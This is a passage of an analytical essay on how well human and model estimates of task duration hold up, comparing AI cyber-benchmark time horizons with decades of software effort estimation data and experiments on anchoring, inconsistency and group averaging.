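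*Import AI 452* describes 291 tasks with completion transcripts and time estimates "calibrated by" ten professionals. This could mean that an expert completed a task and recorded the time, or that experts completed a few tasks and adjusted the estimates for similar ones, so it is unclear how many of the durations were measured. If the typical task took two hours, completing every task once would have taken each professional about 58 hours, so a fair number of the durations are probably estimates.

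*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, gives a range of durations for each benchmark. The table compares these ranges with those Peters used in 2025.

| Benchmark | 2025 durations | 2026 durations | Change at the short end | Change at the long end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 1 to 30 sec | 5 sec to 5.6 min | 5 times as long | 11 times as long |
| NL2Bash | 4 sec to 4 min | 9.5 sec to 18.3 min | 2.4 times | 4.6 times |
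| InterCode-CTF | 10 sec to 10 min | 4.5 to 41.3 min | 27 times | 4.1 times |
| NYU CTF Bench | 2 min to 6 hours | 35.4 min to 6.8 hours | 18 times | 1.1 times |
| Cybench | 2 min to 25 hours | 37.4 min to 6.3 hours | 19 times | A quarter as long |

This comparison is rough because the summary doesn't say whether the 2026 ranges include every task or leave out the extremes. The selection of tasks probably changed too, since The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study used 291 tasks, about half as many as Peters used.

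Still, the competition benchmarks show the pattern one would expect if the first-solve times had misled Peters. Durations for the easiest puzzles, which the most teams would have solved, became about 20 times as long. Those for the hardest puzzles in NYU CTF Bench barely changed, and the top of Cybench's range fell from 25 hours to 6.3. The professionals may have discounted time that the first team spent on other puzzles, or the study may have dropped the hardest task.

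### New durations or newer models?

The best 50% horizon rose from 6 minutes in Peters's study to 3.2 hours in Lyptus Research's, a 32-fold increase. Much of this increase is probably not due to better models. The newest model Peters tested came out in June 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, which had the 3.2-hour horizon, came out in February 2026. Clark (2026) quotes a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024 in *Import AI 452*. At that rate, eight months of progress would make horizons 2.6 times as long, which leaves a factor of about 12 unexplained.

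The newer models' share is probably somewhat larger than this, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend line. If its horizon was twice what the trend predicted, the unexplained factor would be about six.

The new durations could account for much of that. A six-minute horizon depends heavily on tasks that take a few minutes, and the longest tasks in InterCode-CTF went from 10 minutes to 41. But the tests changed too. Peters gave each model one attempt per task and, on the competition puzzles, at most 15 or 25 tool calls, while Lyptus Research allowed two million tokens. According to The Decoder, raising the token limit to ten million increased the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. The higher figure exceeds every benchmark's range in the summary, so it is an extrapolation if those ranges are complete.

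Both studies include GPT-2, from 2019, so they can be compared without newer models. Peters's trend, with a doubling time of about five months and a 2025 horizon of 6 minutes, implies a horizon of less than a tenth of a second for GPT-2. Lyptus Research estimated 30 seconds. The longer durations in CyBashBench explain only part of this increase. The earlier figure is a weak measurement because it is shorter than any task in Peters's study.

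The doubling time since 2019 also changed, from about five months to 9.8. Newer models alone can't explain this, because adding a period with a 5.7-month doubling time wouldn't slow a five-month trend to 9.8 months. The new durations could explain some of it. In 2025, task durations in the five shared benchmarks ranged from 1 second to 25 hours, or 16.5 doublings, and in 2026 they ranged from 5 seconds to 6.8 hours, or 12.3 doublings. If the whole scale shrank in that proportion, the same progress would span fewer doublings, and a five-month doubling time would become 6.7 months.

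A researcher could isolate the effect of the durations on the horizons by refitting the curves to the 2025 models' successes and failures on the tasks that both studies used, with the 2026 durations in place of Peters's. This wouldn't require running any of the models again, because Peters published the logs of the 2025 tests and Lyptus Research has put its data on GitHub and Hugging Face.

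## Developers' estimates compared with recorded hours

Software companies routinely estimate how long work will take and then record the hours it takes. Their records contain tens of thousands of estimates to check, far more than benchmark researchers have. One important difference from METR's estimates is that the person estimating usually knows who will do the work, and is often the one who does it.

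### Overruns on whole projects

In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen compared ten surveys and concluded that 60–80% of software projects go over budget or finish late. They put the average overrun in cost or effort at 30–40%.

Three of the surveys found a typical cost overrun of 33% or 34%. A fourth, the Standish Group's often-quoted Chaos Report, gave 89%. Moløkken and Jørgensen doubted that figure because the company wouldn't explain how it had chosen its sample. The company's questionnaire also seemed to have no option for projects that finished ahead of plan, so managers may have had to report them as overruns of less than 20%.

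None of the other surveys used a random sample, and response rates ranged from 22.5% to 51.4%. Many relied on managers to report overruns, which they may have understated. The projects were also much larger than benchmark tasks. In one survey they averaged 102 person-months, or about 17,000 hours.

An overrun of 33% means the estimate was three quarters of the actual figure, a base-2 log error of −0.4. But the mean overrun is larger than the typical one, because a few very late projects can raise it a lot. Khatibi and Ibrahim (2012), in *Efficient Indicators to Evaluate the Status of Software Development Effort Estimation*, cite a survey with a mean effort overrun of 44% and a median of 21%. The typical estimate in that survey was too low by a factor of 1.2, a log error of about −0.3.

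If the ratios of actual to estimated effort follow a log-normal distribution, those two figures imply a log standard deviation of about 0.6. One standard deviation is a factor of 1.8, so the noise is much larger than the bias. Under this distribution, 63% of projects would exceed their estimates, in line with the other surveys, and a fifth would take more than twice the estimated effort. Only a few projects took that much, so the real spread may be smaller.

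### Experts against formal models

METR's researchers judge durations without a published formula. Software researchers have spent decades trying to replace this kind of judgment with formal models, which often look like this:

effort = a × sizeᵇ × adjustment

The size might be the number of lines of code, and the adjustment depends on things like the team's skill and how reliable the software has to be. The constants a and b come from finished projects.

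So far, models haven't been clearly more accurate than experts. Jørgensen (2007), in *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort*, reviewed 16 studies that compared the two. Experts were more accurate on average in ten studies and models in six. The six studies of real projects split evenly. In the twelve studies that reported errors as percentages, the average error, weighted by number of estimates, was 99% for experts and 107% for models. Without one laboratory study with especially inaccurate estimates, both averages were 78%.

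This is unusual, because in many other fields simple formulas do at least as well as experts. Jørgensen suggests that software changes too quickly for relationships found in old projects to stay reliable. Experts may also know things a model leaves out, such as that one of the developers has just solved a similar problem. But that can't be the whole explanation, because experts were also more accurate in three of the four studies that gave experts and models the same information.

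In *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation*, Menzies, Yang and colleagues (2016) argue for estimating software effort with models. They tested several newer methods against COCOMO, a formula whose 2000 version describes a project by 23 attributes, and none did better. They also note that a model gives an answer in seconds, while one elaborate expert procedure took 48 person-days of work. Their tests only compared models with each other, so they don't show that COCOMO is more accurate than an expert.

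COCOMO also needs the size of the program, which nobody knows before writing it. Derek Jones has analyzed most of the public data on single tasks. His blog post *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (Shape of Code, 2024) objects that developers estimate line counts very inaccurately and that different developers need different amounts of code for the same feature. A benchmark's makers can often count the lines in a reference solution, but a short fix can take a long time to find.

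A formula might work better for METR if it were based on METR's own baselines. In Jørgensen's review, models built only from an organization's own projects were more accurate than the average expert in four studies and less accurate in two, with mixed results in three more. Models with only general adjustments were more accurate in one study and less accurate in four. METR could also average a formula's estimate with a researcher's. Four of the studies combined model and expert estimates, and the results were about as accurate as the best single method.

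The choice of expert matters at least as much. In each of the only two studies that allowed a comparison of individuals, the best expert beat every model and the worst lost to every model. A person's record gives some indication of how they will do. Among twenty professionals with similar backgrounds, accuracy on past programming tasks had a correlation of 0.40 with accuracy on future ones. Comparing two people's past errors would have identified the more overoptimistic one 68% of the time.

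Experts are less good at judging how wrong they might be. Jørgensen reports that the ranges software professionals are 90% sure of contain the actual effort only 60–70% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, a range that is right 65% of the time is a little over half as wide on that scale as a 90% range should be. Someone who is 90% sure that a task will take 4 to 16 hours should therefore give a range of about 2.4 to 27 hours.

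### Estimates of single tasks

Single programming tasks are much closer in size to benchmark tasks. *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (Jones and Cullum, 2019) examines ten years of records from Software in Partnership (SiP), an insurance software company that Cullum ran. Its 22 developers estimated 10,266 tasks, which ranged from under an hour to hundreds of hours. In about 86% of cases, the same developer made the estimate and did the work alone.

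Shape of Code's *Over/under estimation factor for ‘most estimates’* (2022) covers 8,252 tasks after excluding unfinished and cancelled ones. Of these, 30% took longer than estimated, 33% took less time and 37% took exactly as long as estimated. About 68% of the estimates were within a factor of two and 95% within a factor of four, which implies a log standard deviation of about 0.7.

That is better than METR's estimates, about 80% of which were within a factor of four. It is also slightly better than the 0.78 that METR found for a single baseline, so a SiP developer's guess predicted the recorded time a little more closely than one baseliner's time predicts how long a METR task typically takes.

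*The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) analyzes a larger set of tasks, with less encouraging results. It covers 61,817 tasks from 45 projects in fields such as avionics and business intelligence, and the 247 people who did them timed their work with an electronic stopwatch. The ranges that Shape of Code gives for this data imply a log standard deviation of about 1.05, the same as for METR's estimates, so only about half the estimates would be within a factor of two of the recorded times.

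Both spreads are measured around a fitted curve, so they leave out any error that the curve itself corrects. The curves for the two datasets are:

SiP: actual hours = 1.1 × (estimated hours)^0.87

CESAW: actual minutes = 1.5 × (estimated minutes)^0.85

The table shows what they predict for estimates of different lengths.

| Estimate | Typical recorded time, SiP | Typical recorded time, CESAW |
|---|---|---|
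| 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour 6 minutes | 49 minutes |
| 8 hours | 6.7 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 30 hours | 21 hours | 15 hours |

SiP tasks estimated at less than about two hours tended to take longer than estimated, while those with higher estimates tended to take less time. In CESAW, the change came at about 15 minutes. The last row is uncertain, especially for CESAW, because few of its tasks were that long. But SiP tasks estimated at 100 hours took a geometric mean of 38 hours, which is even less than the curve predicts.

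Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2021* (2021) puts the exponent at about 0.9, give or take 0.05, for most projects, while the constant in front varies from project to project.

Noisy estimates should produce exponents below 1, for the same reason that METR's longest estimates are probably too long. The exponents for SiP and CESAW are closer to 1 than the 0.67 that noise alone produced in the earlier example of a collection centered on one hour.

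Developers also had reasons to lean this way. SiP's clients sat with the development team and reacted badly to late work, so the company learned to add 5–20% to its estimates, depending on a task's complexity. METR researchers have no such clients and may not add this margin. For short tasks, Cullum pointed to interruptions, since spending five minutes on a colleague's question adds a sixth to a half-hour task but hardly affects a seven-hour one.

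### Long estimates and long tasks

These results and the common experience that long jobs take longer than expected can both be true, because tasks with long estimates aren't the same group as tasks that took a long time.

The SiP curve predicts the recorded time from the estimate, and a second curve can predict the estimate from the recorded time. When both are straight lines on a log scale, the product of their slopes is the share of the variance that the estimates explain. That share was about 70% for SiP and 52% for CESAW. Dividing it by the first curve's slope gives a second slope of about 0.8 for SiP (0.70/0.87) and 0.6 for CESAW (0.52/0.85).

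If one task took ten times as long as another, its estimate was typically only 6.3 times as long in SiP and about four times as long in CESAW. Tasks that turned out to be very long had therefore usually been underestimated, even though very long estimates had usually been too high.

Whether a long estimate for a METR task is likely to be too high or too low depends on the evidence that the task is long. If the only evidence is a researcher's guess of 30 hours, the best correction is downwards. If several capable people have also failed to finish within eight hours, that is independent evidence that the task is long, and the guess may well be too low. METR's suite contains both kinds of task, so applying a single correction to all the long estimates would be wrong for some of them.

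### How accurate task estimates add up to late projects

Projects can also overrun when the median task takes as long as estimated. A task estimated at one hour can finish at most an hour early, but it can run ten hours over. In SiP, tasks estimated at one hour had a median recorded time of one hour but a mean of almost 1.4 hours, so ten of them would take nearly 14 hours on average.

Bernhardsson (2019), in *Why software projects take longer than you think*, describes this as the difference between estimating a median and estimating a mean. For a log-normal distribution with log standard deviation s, the mean is larger than the median by this factor:

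mean / median = e^(s²/2)

With SiP's value of 0.7, the factor is 1.28, so a project of many such tasks would overrun by about 28% even if every estimate were an accurate median. That is close to the 30–40% overrun in the surveys. Much of the usual overrun could therefore arise without optimism or unforeseen work, though both may contribute.

This kind of overrun is no reason to lengthen METR's estimates, because METR uses the geometric mean of people's times, which equals the median for a log-normal distribution. The overrun could matter if an estimator splits a long task into steps and adds up the typical time for each. With SiP's spread and many steps, the total would be about 22% too short.

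Splitting a task and adding up the estimates for its parts may still help. CESAW's projects grouped their tasks into components, and Jones and Nichols also fitted a curve to the components' totals. A component whose estimates added up to eight hours typically took about 7.7 hours, compared with 4.8 hours for a single task estimated at eight. High and low errors partly cancel when estimates are added, and long estimates tend to be too high, which has less effect when the pieces are small.

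Bernhardsson's data also had more extreme errors than a bell curve would produce. The median ratio of actual to estimated time was exactly 1, but the fitted distribution implied that one task in 100 takes over 32 times its estimate. Under a bell curve with METR's log standard deviation of 1.05, only about one task in 2,000 would take that long. If METR's estimates have similarly heavy tails, its simulations include too few extreme errors.

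Poor records may partly explain the extreme cases, however. Bernhardsson doesn't name the dataset, but it may be the SiP data, because it had an odd spike at exactly seven hours, the length of SiP's working day. Cullum found that some SiP developers had left routine tasks open and kept adding hours to them. One task estimated at 14 hours ended up with 112.64 recorded hours, though the estimate may have been fine for a single round of the work.

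### Round numbers, personal habits and practice

Developers favor round numbers. Six values made up 54% of SiP's estimates, with peaks at 7, 14, 21, 28 and 35 hours, which are whole numbers of seven-hour working days. Developers estimated many tasks at five or seven hours, but very few at six.

Rounding adds little error to the estimates. Suppose a developer can predict a time well but reports only 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 hours, whichever is closest on a log scale. Rounding then changes the prediction by at most a factor of 1.41 and adds error with a log standard deviation of about 0.2. That would account for about 8% of the variance in SiP's errors, so asking METR's researchers for more precise numbers would make little difference.

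Personal habits have a larger effect. In the CESAW project with the most tasks, Jones and Nichols found that the accuracy of estimates for inspecting other people's work varied by a factor of more than ten between inspectors. At SiP, one very cautious junior developer consistently overestimated, while two people in sales and client management consistently underestimated. Cullum thought these two probably underestimated because nobody reviewed their estimates at the weekly meetings.

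This matters for benchmarks because a few researchers may have made most of the estimates. If one of them usually guesses too high, comparing a handful of that researcher's estimates with measured times could show roughly by what factor to reduce the rest. METR hasn't said who made which estimates.

More experience doesn't seem to remove these habits. Jones and Cullum expected SiP's developers to become more accurate over the years, but their own predictions barely improved when they accounted for practice. Jones and Nichols found the same in four CESAW projects. SiP's developers showed little improvement even though they had regular feedback from the company, which compared estimates with recorded hours every Friday.

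The developers may have learned to work faster. If a developer becomes twice as fast and halves the estimates to match, the ratio between estimated and actual time stays the same. Cullum thought that accuracy did improve while SiP was building its main products, then mattered less once the company was mostly supporting them. By then, the team had found that clients were happier with a high estimate and an early finish. Years of ordinary practice and feedback weren't enough to improve accuracy overall, but the data don't prove that people can't learn to estimate better.

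### Checks from the AI era

Estimates and recorded hours agree much more closely in a newer dataset. Shape of Code's *Task implementation time with/without LLM access* (2026) describes 4,271 task records from Kultrix, a small product studio in Lviv, Ukraine, covering March 2025 to October 2026. Oleksandr Padura, who runs the studio, attributes this agreement to the work the team does before estimating. The team builds a clickable prototype with the help of a coding agent and has the client check it, which gives the developers an idea of what the job involves.

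The explanation is plausible, and METR's QA runs could help its estimates in a similar way. But these tasks also varied less in length than SiP's, averaging 5.6 hours with a standard deviation of 2.7, and their recorded times had a peak at eight hours. A developer who estimates a day and later records a day will appear accurate even if the work took six hours.

AI tools can also make familiar work harder to predict. In METR's 2025 randomized trial, 16 experienced open-source developers forecast how long 246 issues would take them with and without AI. They expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. They misjudged AI's effect by a factor of about 1.6 (1.19/0.76).

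The developers still had this bias after doing the work, when they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. This is a reason to be careful with any duration based on someone's impression of how long a task took, including hours a playtester reports without a timer.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) compared developers' and Claude's estimates with tracked times for real software tasks. Claude's estimates were informative, but the developers' followed the tracked times more closely. However, the comparison used correlations, which would have been the same if Claude had doubled every estimate.

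The time horizons for the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML are based entirely on language models' estimates. The models' estimates for the same task sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, and without measured times there is no way to tell which was closest.

### How an estimate affects the hours recorded

Estimates look more accurate than they are when people adjust the work to fit them. Trendowicz, Münch and Jeffery (2008), in *State of the Practice in Software Effort Estimation*, observe that projects given too much time typically expand to use it, while teams given too little cut features and quality to fit the plan. If a developer estimates eight hours for a job that needs five, then spends three more polishing it, the recorded time will match the estimate exactly.

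SiP's recorded hours could easily have been inaccurate. Developers usually entered their hours from memory at the end of the day, and the system sent increasingly urgent emails if they hadn't accounted for seven hours. Someone who finished a task half an hour early might spend the time on calls or housekeeping, and some of that time may have been recorded under the original task. Shape of Code reports that 44% of the 1,525 tasks estimated at one hour were recorded as taking exactly one hour, which is more regular than real work is likely to be.

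Rounding from memory only partly explains why recorded times often match estimates. CESAW's developers timed their work with a stopwatch, yet the most common recorded time was still the estimated one. Some of them probably sped up or slowed down to meet the estimate, which they were expected to treat as a commitment.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose the recorded time is a compromise between the estimate and the time the task would have taken if nobody had made one:

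log(recorded) = w × log(estimate) + (1 − w) × log(natural time)

If w is 0, the estimate has no influence, and if w is 1, every task takes exactly as long as estimated. The error in the records is the real error multiplied by 1 − w. With w at one third, SiP's log standard deviation of 0.7 would correspond to a real one of 1.05, the same as for CESAW and METR. A moderate pull towards the estimate could therefore explain all of SiP's advantage.

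Nobody has measured w, but the exact matches suggest that the pull was substantial. SiP's developers also had real advantages, since they knew the code and their own working speed. If about 68% of SiP's estimates were within a factor of two of the recorded hours and 37% matched exactly, then about half of the remaining estimates were within a factor of two, the same share as for METR's estimates. Leaving out every exact match understates the developers' accuracy, because some of those estimates must have been good, so the real share was probably between half and 68%.

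The same pull would also make long estimates look more accurate than they are. If w is one third, SiP's exponent of 0.87 would correspond to an exponent of about 0.8 for the natural times. A task estimated at 30 hours would then typically take about 18 hours if nobody worked to the estimate, rather than the recorded 21.

METR's own comparison should be less affected by people stretching the work to match an estimate, because its researchers made the estimates and other people did the tasks, with a bonus for finishing quickly.

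The records also leave out work that nobody finished. Trendowicz and colleagues cite a figure of 19% for software projects never completed, and the surveys' overruns can't include those projects' final cost. In SiP's data, 1,848 tasks were still unfinished and 166 had been cancelled, together 20% of the estimates. The share of estimates within a factor of two would fall from 68% to 55% if all of these had missed by more than that, and rise to 74% if none had.

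The true figure could be anywhere in that range, because an unfinished task isn't necessarily difficult. SiP's developers sometimes forgot to close tasks they had completed, and the company cancelled some large placeholder tasks after splitting them into smaller ones. CESAW's task records include only tasks that somebody worked on, so they don't show how many estimated tasks the teams never started.

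## Experiments on inconsistency, anchoring and group estimates in software

Company records show how far estimates were from recorded hours, but rarely why. Experiments can isolate one cause at a time, for example by giving a developer the same task twice or changing one sentence in its description. Participants seldom do the work afterwards, so most of these experiments measure how easily estimates change rather than how accurate they are.

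### The same task, estimated twice

In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen paid seven experienced software consultants to estimate 60 tasks in three sessions about a month apart. Six of the tasks appeared in two different sessions, hidden among the others. All the tasks were changes to the same web-based system, and the consultants estimated how many hours they would need to make and test each change themselves.

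The higher of a developer's two estimates for the same task exceeded the lower by a median of 50% and a mean of 71%. One developer estimated a task at 80 hours the first time and 30 hours the second. Every developer had at least one pair of estimates that differed by a factor of two or more. The second estimates were only about 4% higher overall, so nearly all of the variation was noise.

The paper lists all 42 pairs, which makes it possible to compare this noise with METR's errors. A single estimate had a log standard deviation of about 0.42 around the same person's average for that task. METR's estimates had a log standard deviation of 1.05 around the measured times. Variances add, so the share of METR's variance that this noise would explain is:

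0.42² / 1.05² = 0.16

If METR's researchers are as inconsistent as these developers, about a sixth of the variance in their errors comes from the same person giving different estimates for the same task. Removing all of this inconsistency would lower the standard deviation of the errors only from 1.05 to 0.96. Asking the same researcher again a month later and averaging the two answers would lower it to 1.01, which is too small an improvement to justify the extra work.

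Estimates of the same task varied more between developers than between one developer's first and second attempts. For the task that one developer estimated at 80 hours and then 30, another estimated 7 hours and then 5.5. Some of this disagreement may be justified, because the developers were not all predicting the same person's working time.

The study had only seven participants, and Grimstad and Jørgensen had chosen most of them for being unusually accurate or inaccurate in an earlier experiment. The accurate ones weren't clearly more consistent. The correlation between accuracy and consistency changed sign when the researchers left out one developer, so a consistency test wouldn't be a reliable way to find good estimators. The task descriptions were also clearer than usual, which should have made the estimates more consistent than they would be at work.

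### Numbers that pull estimates towards them

For a master's thesis, Aranda asked 23 people, mostly graduate students in computer science, how many months a software project would take. They all read the same 13 pages about the project, except for one sentence. In that sentence, a manager who admits having no experience with software projects guesses 2 months, guesses 20 months or declines to guess, depending on the version.

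People who read "20 months" gave estimates more than twice as long as those who read "2 months" (p < 0.001) or saw no guess (p < 0.01). The low guess made no significant difference. The thirteen participants who had estimated real projects before showed the same pattern.

Erik Løhre tested 381 professional developers for a doctoral thesis, and Løhre and Jørgensen (2016) covered the same subject in a journal paper, *Numerical anchors and their strong effects on software development effort estimates*. Science Norway's *This makes us miss the mark in completion time* describes two of the thesis experiments. In one, Løhre asked some developers whether a library system would take less than 10 hours, and then had them estimate it. In the other, some developers first judged how likely a mapping application was to take less than 1,000 hours.

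In an experiment in Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's *Time Predictions*, software professionals estimating a task were told that the customer expected it to take 800, 40 or 4 hours, but were instructed to disregard this. Even though the 4-hour anchor was absurd, it lowered the estimates more than the 40-hour anchor did.

The last column of the table shows how far each anchor moved the estimate, as a share of the distance between the unanchored estimate and the anchor on a log scale. An estimate equal to the anchor would score 100%.

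| Experiment | Anchor | Estimate without it | Estimate with it | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aranda | 2 months | 8.3 months | 6.8 months | 14% |
| Aranda | 20 months | 8.3 months | 17.4 months | 84% |
| Løhre, library system | 10 hours | 60 hours | 30 hours | 39% |
| Løhre, mapping application | 1,000 hours | 40 hours | 160 hours | 43% |
| Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen | 4 hours | 160 hours | 60 hours | 27% |
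| Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen | 40 hours | 160 hours | 100 hours | 34% |
| Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen | 800 hours | 160 hours | 300 hours | 39% |

Aranda's figures are the least reliable, because each group had only six to nine people. In the experiments with professionals, estimates moved roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way toward the anchor.

Misleading information seems to affect estimates less in business. Aranda (2011), in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, reviews a field experiment in which Jørgensen and Grimstad paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five projects. According to Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, these companies were affected somewhat less than people in laboratories. A short deadline had the largest effect. Companies told that the work should be finished within three weeks estimated fewer hours,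 although a rushed project usually needs a larger team and more coordination.

A previous estimate can also be an anchor. In Grimstad and Jørgensen's *A Preliminary Study of Sequence Effects in Judgment-based Software Development Work-Effort Estimation*, 56 professionals from one company estimated a medium-sized task after estimating either a large or a small one. The median estimate was 195 hours after the large task and 95 hours after the small one. Someone who estimates a family of benchmark tasks in order of difficulty could easily make the same kind of error.

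Language models' estimates also depend on how the question is asked. *Impact of Request Formats on Effort Estimation* used language models to repeat experiments in which people estimated how much work they could do in a given number of hours, instead of how many hours the work would take. The models gave lower estimates in this format, as software professionals had, and the number of hours in the question acted as an anchor. This matters for suites such as Peters's, in which Claude estimated durations after seeing a few examples.

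### Work that nobody has to do

Irrelevant information other than a duration can also change an estimate. *Is it Possible to Disregard Obsolete Requirements?* (Gren and Berntsson Svensson, 2021) reports six experiments with 461 participants, 359 of them students. In the first four experiments, one group estimated a short list of requirements and a second group estimated a longer list. A third group saw the longer list but was told to leave out the extra requirements, so it had the same work to estimate as the first group.

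| Participants | Short list | Longer list | Longer list, extras excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's students (4 requirements, 1 extra) | 4.4 weeks | 5.9 weeks | 9.4 weeks |
| Master's students (8 requirements, 2 extra) | 4.9 weeks | 7.9 weeks | 10.8 weeks |
| 75 practitioners (8 requirements, 2 extra) | 4.6 weeks | 6.7 weeks | 8.3 weeks |

(The first row combines two of the six experiments with an earlier one of the same design.)

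The practitioners' colleagues later built the eight requirements in 3.5 weeks. The estimates from the short list were about a third too high, and those from the list with exclusions 2.4 times too high.

Gren and Berntsson Svensson partly attribute the effect to anchoring on a larger system. Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because the third group's estimates were higher than those of people who had to build everything. The exclusions may have made the project look unstable, or the instruction may have confused people, as the researchers acknowledge.

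The effect was smaller when people estimated their own work. In the fifth experiment, 27 practitioners from five teams estimated requirements from their upcoming work. Their team averages were within 3% of the recorded hours when every listed requirement was current, and 10–40% too high when 9–25% were obsolete. Estimates within 3% are suspiciously accurate, and the teams may have worked to their estimates, as many developers do. But that would make it harder to explain why they finished so early in the periods with obsolete requirements, so the difference between the two conditions still looks real.

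In the last experiment, the teams planned work in their usual way without knowing the study was still going on. In most planning periods, their managers had marked 10–22% of the backlog as obsolete. The teams' estimates for those periods were mostly 22–63% too high. Afterwards the teams were surprised and couldn't explain the overestimates.

HCAST has tasks with easy and hard versions. An author who estimates the easy version after seeing the hard version's requirements is in a similar position to the third group. This might help explain why METR's dataset listed one easy version at 18 hours and its hard version at 10, but nobody has tested this explanation.

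### Ranges that are too narrow

Estimators rarely give ranges wide enough to allow for all this. Aranda's participants thought their estimates might be off by 26% on average, but their estimates for the same project ranged from 3 to 28 months.

In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken searched more than 100 industrial projects for estimated ranges that they could compare with recorded hours, and found suitable records for only three. The managers of those projects had meant the ranges to be wide enough that the actual hours were very unlikely to fall outside them, but the ranges contained the actual hours for just 21%, 33% and 44% of activities.

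The same researchers then asked 20 professionals at an e-commerce software company to estimate a completed project that had taken the company about 2,400 hours. The participants had the original specification but didn't know the project, and each gave a range they were 90% sure of. Only two of the 20 ranges contained the actual figure, and all 20 best guesses were below it.

That is much worse than the 60–70% in Jørgensen's 2007 review, but a hit rate based on one project is unreliable, because nearly everybody would miss if the project was unusually slow. The project did run well over the company's own estimate of 1,240 hours, although its leader reported no exceptional problems.

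Estimators may hardly consider the confidence level when they set a range. Jørgensen and colleagues asked 105 students for ranges at one of four confidence levels. The median width was 0.8 times the estimate at 50% confidence and 0.7 times at 75%, 90% and 99%. A 99% range should have been about four times as wide as a 50% one. Some professionals also have a reason to keep their ranges narrow. One told the researchers that a very wide range would look like "a total lack of competence".

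METR's factor of 4 comes from comparing estimates with measured times, so it is more trustworthy than any range its estimators might have given.

### Splitting a task into parts

The usual advice for a large task is to estimate its parts and add them up. When Grimstad and Jørgensen added up each developer's estimates for the six repeated tasks, the gap between the first and second totals was 36%, compared with 50% for single tasks. If the six tasks had been equally large and the errors independent, the gap would have fallen to about 18%. A few large tasks made up most of each total, so errors on the smaller tasks could offset little of the error on the large ones.

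Splitting a project into parts reduces noise, but it can introduce bias if the estimator forgets some of them. The 20 professionals in Jørgensen and colleagues' experiment had four roles. Software developers made the most detailed breakdowns and gave the lowest estimates, averaging 665 hours for the 2,400-hour project. Engagement managers, who dealt with customers and had less technical knowledge, averaged 1,487 hours. The researchers suspect that the detailed breakdowns left out activities, but the developers also weren't used to estimating whole projects, which could also explain their low estimates.

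A 1997 experiment by Connolly and Dean gave more support to splitting estimates. Gren and Berntsson Svensson report that its student programmers estimated better when they broke the estimate down and considered a lower and an upper limit. The CESAW records also support splitting, since totals for components were closer to the recorded time than long estimates for single tasks.

Benchmark authors are particularly at risk of leaving work out of their estimates. If they add up the steps of their own solution, the total will tend to be too short unless they also allow time for other people's wrong turns.

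### Independent estimates followed by discussion

In two methods, several people estimate separately before they confer. In the Delphi method, experts give their forecasts anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Planning poker is a faster version for software teams. Each developer picks a numbered card, they all reveal their cards at once, and those with the highest and lowest numbers explain their estimates before another round.

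In planning poker, estimators reveal their cards together, which stops the first speaker's number from anchoring everyone else. But Mohanani, Salman and colleagues (2017) point out in *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* that the method isn't designed to correct optimism. It also does nothing about an anchor everybody saw beforehand. Mohanani and colleagues reviewed 65 articles on biases in software engineering and found little research on how to reduce those biases.

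The experiment with the 20 professionals came close to testing this kind of procedure. After estimating alone, they formed five teams of four, and each team discussed the project and agreed on an estimate. The average estimate rose from 1,088 hours to 1,548, or from 45% of the actual effort to 65%. Averaging the individual estimates would have left it at 45%, so the discussion brought the estimates closer to the actual effort, perhaps by reminding people of work they had missed.

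It improved the ranges less. Two of the five teams gave ranges that contained the actual hours, and each of those teams included one of the two people whose own ranges had already done so. On average, the team ranges were no wider than the individual ones. They did better because the estimates at their center were higher.

Discussion that raises estimates makes them more accurate only when they are too low. METR's longest estimates are probably too high already, so a discussion that kept adding possible difficulties could make them worse. The teams in Gren and Berntsson Svensson's last experiment also estimated together, and they still overestimated when they could see obsolete requirements.

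### Why averaging helps only so far

Averaging several people's estimates cancels the errors that are peculiar to each person. It doesn't cancel errors they share, such as those from a misleading task description or an anchor they have all seen. If s² is the shared variance and u² is each person's own variance, the average of n estimates has this standard deviation:

√(s² + u²/n)

METR's total variance for one estimate is 1.05², or 1.10. If half of this variance is shared across estimators, the average of four estimates has a standard deviation of √(0.55 + 0.55/4), or about 0.83.

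| Estimators | Log standard deviation, half the variance shared | 80% are within a factor of | Log standard deviation, nothing shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 3.8 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 3.2 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 2.9 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 2.7 | 0.33 |
| No limit | 0.74 | 2.6 | 0 |

Ten estimators would then be only as accurate as one successful baseline, which also has a log standard deviation of 0.78. Four would give most of the possible improvement in accuracy. If the estimators shared no error, two would be slightly more accurate than a baseline.

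The even split between individual and shared variance is an assumption, because METR hasn't published several people's estimates of the same tasks. Grimstad and Jørgensen's data provide a rough check. Single estimates of the same task had a variance of about 0.44 around the group's average, including each person's own inconsistency. If METR's estimators disagree that much, 40% of their variance is individual and 60% is shared, and averaging four estimators would reduce the standard deviation to 0.88. The shared part could be even larger, since the seven developers were predicting their own working times and so had good reasons to differ.

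Averaging does little to correct a large error that all the estimators share. The 20 professionals' estimates ranged widely, from 220 to 2,286 hours, but every one was too low, so their average was too low as well.

### Warnings, feedback and finished tasks

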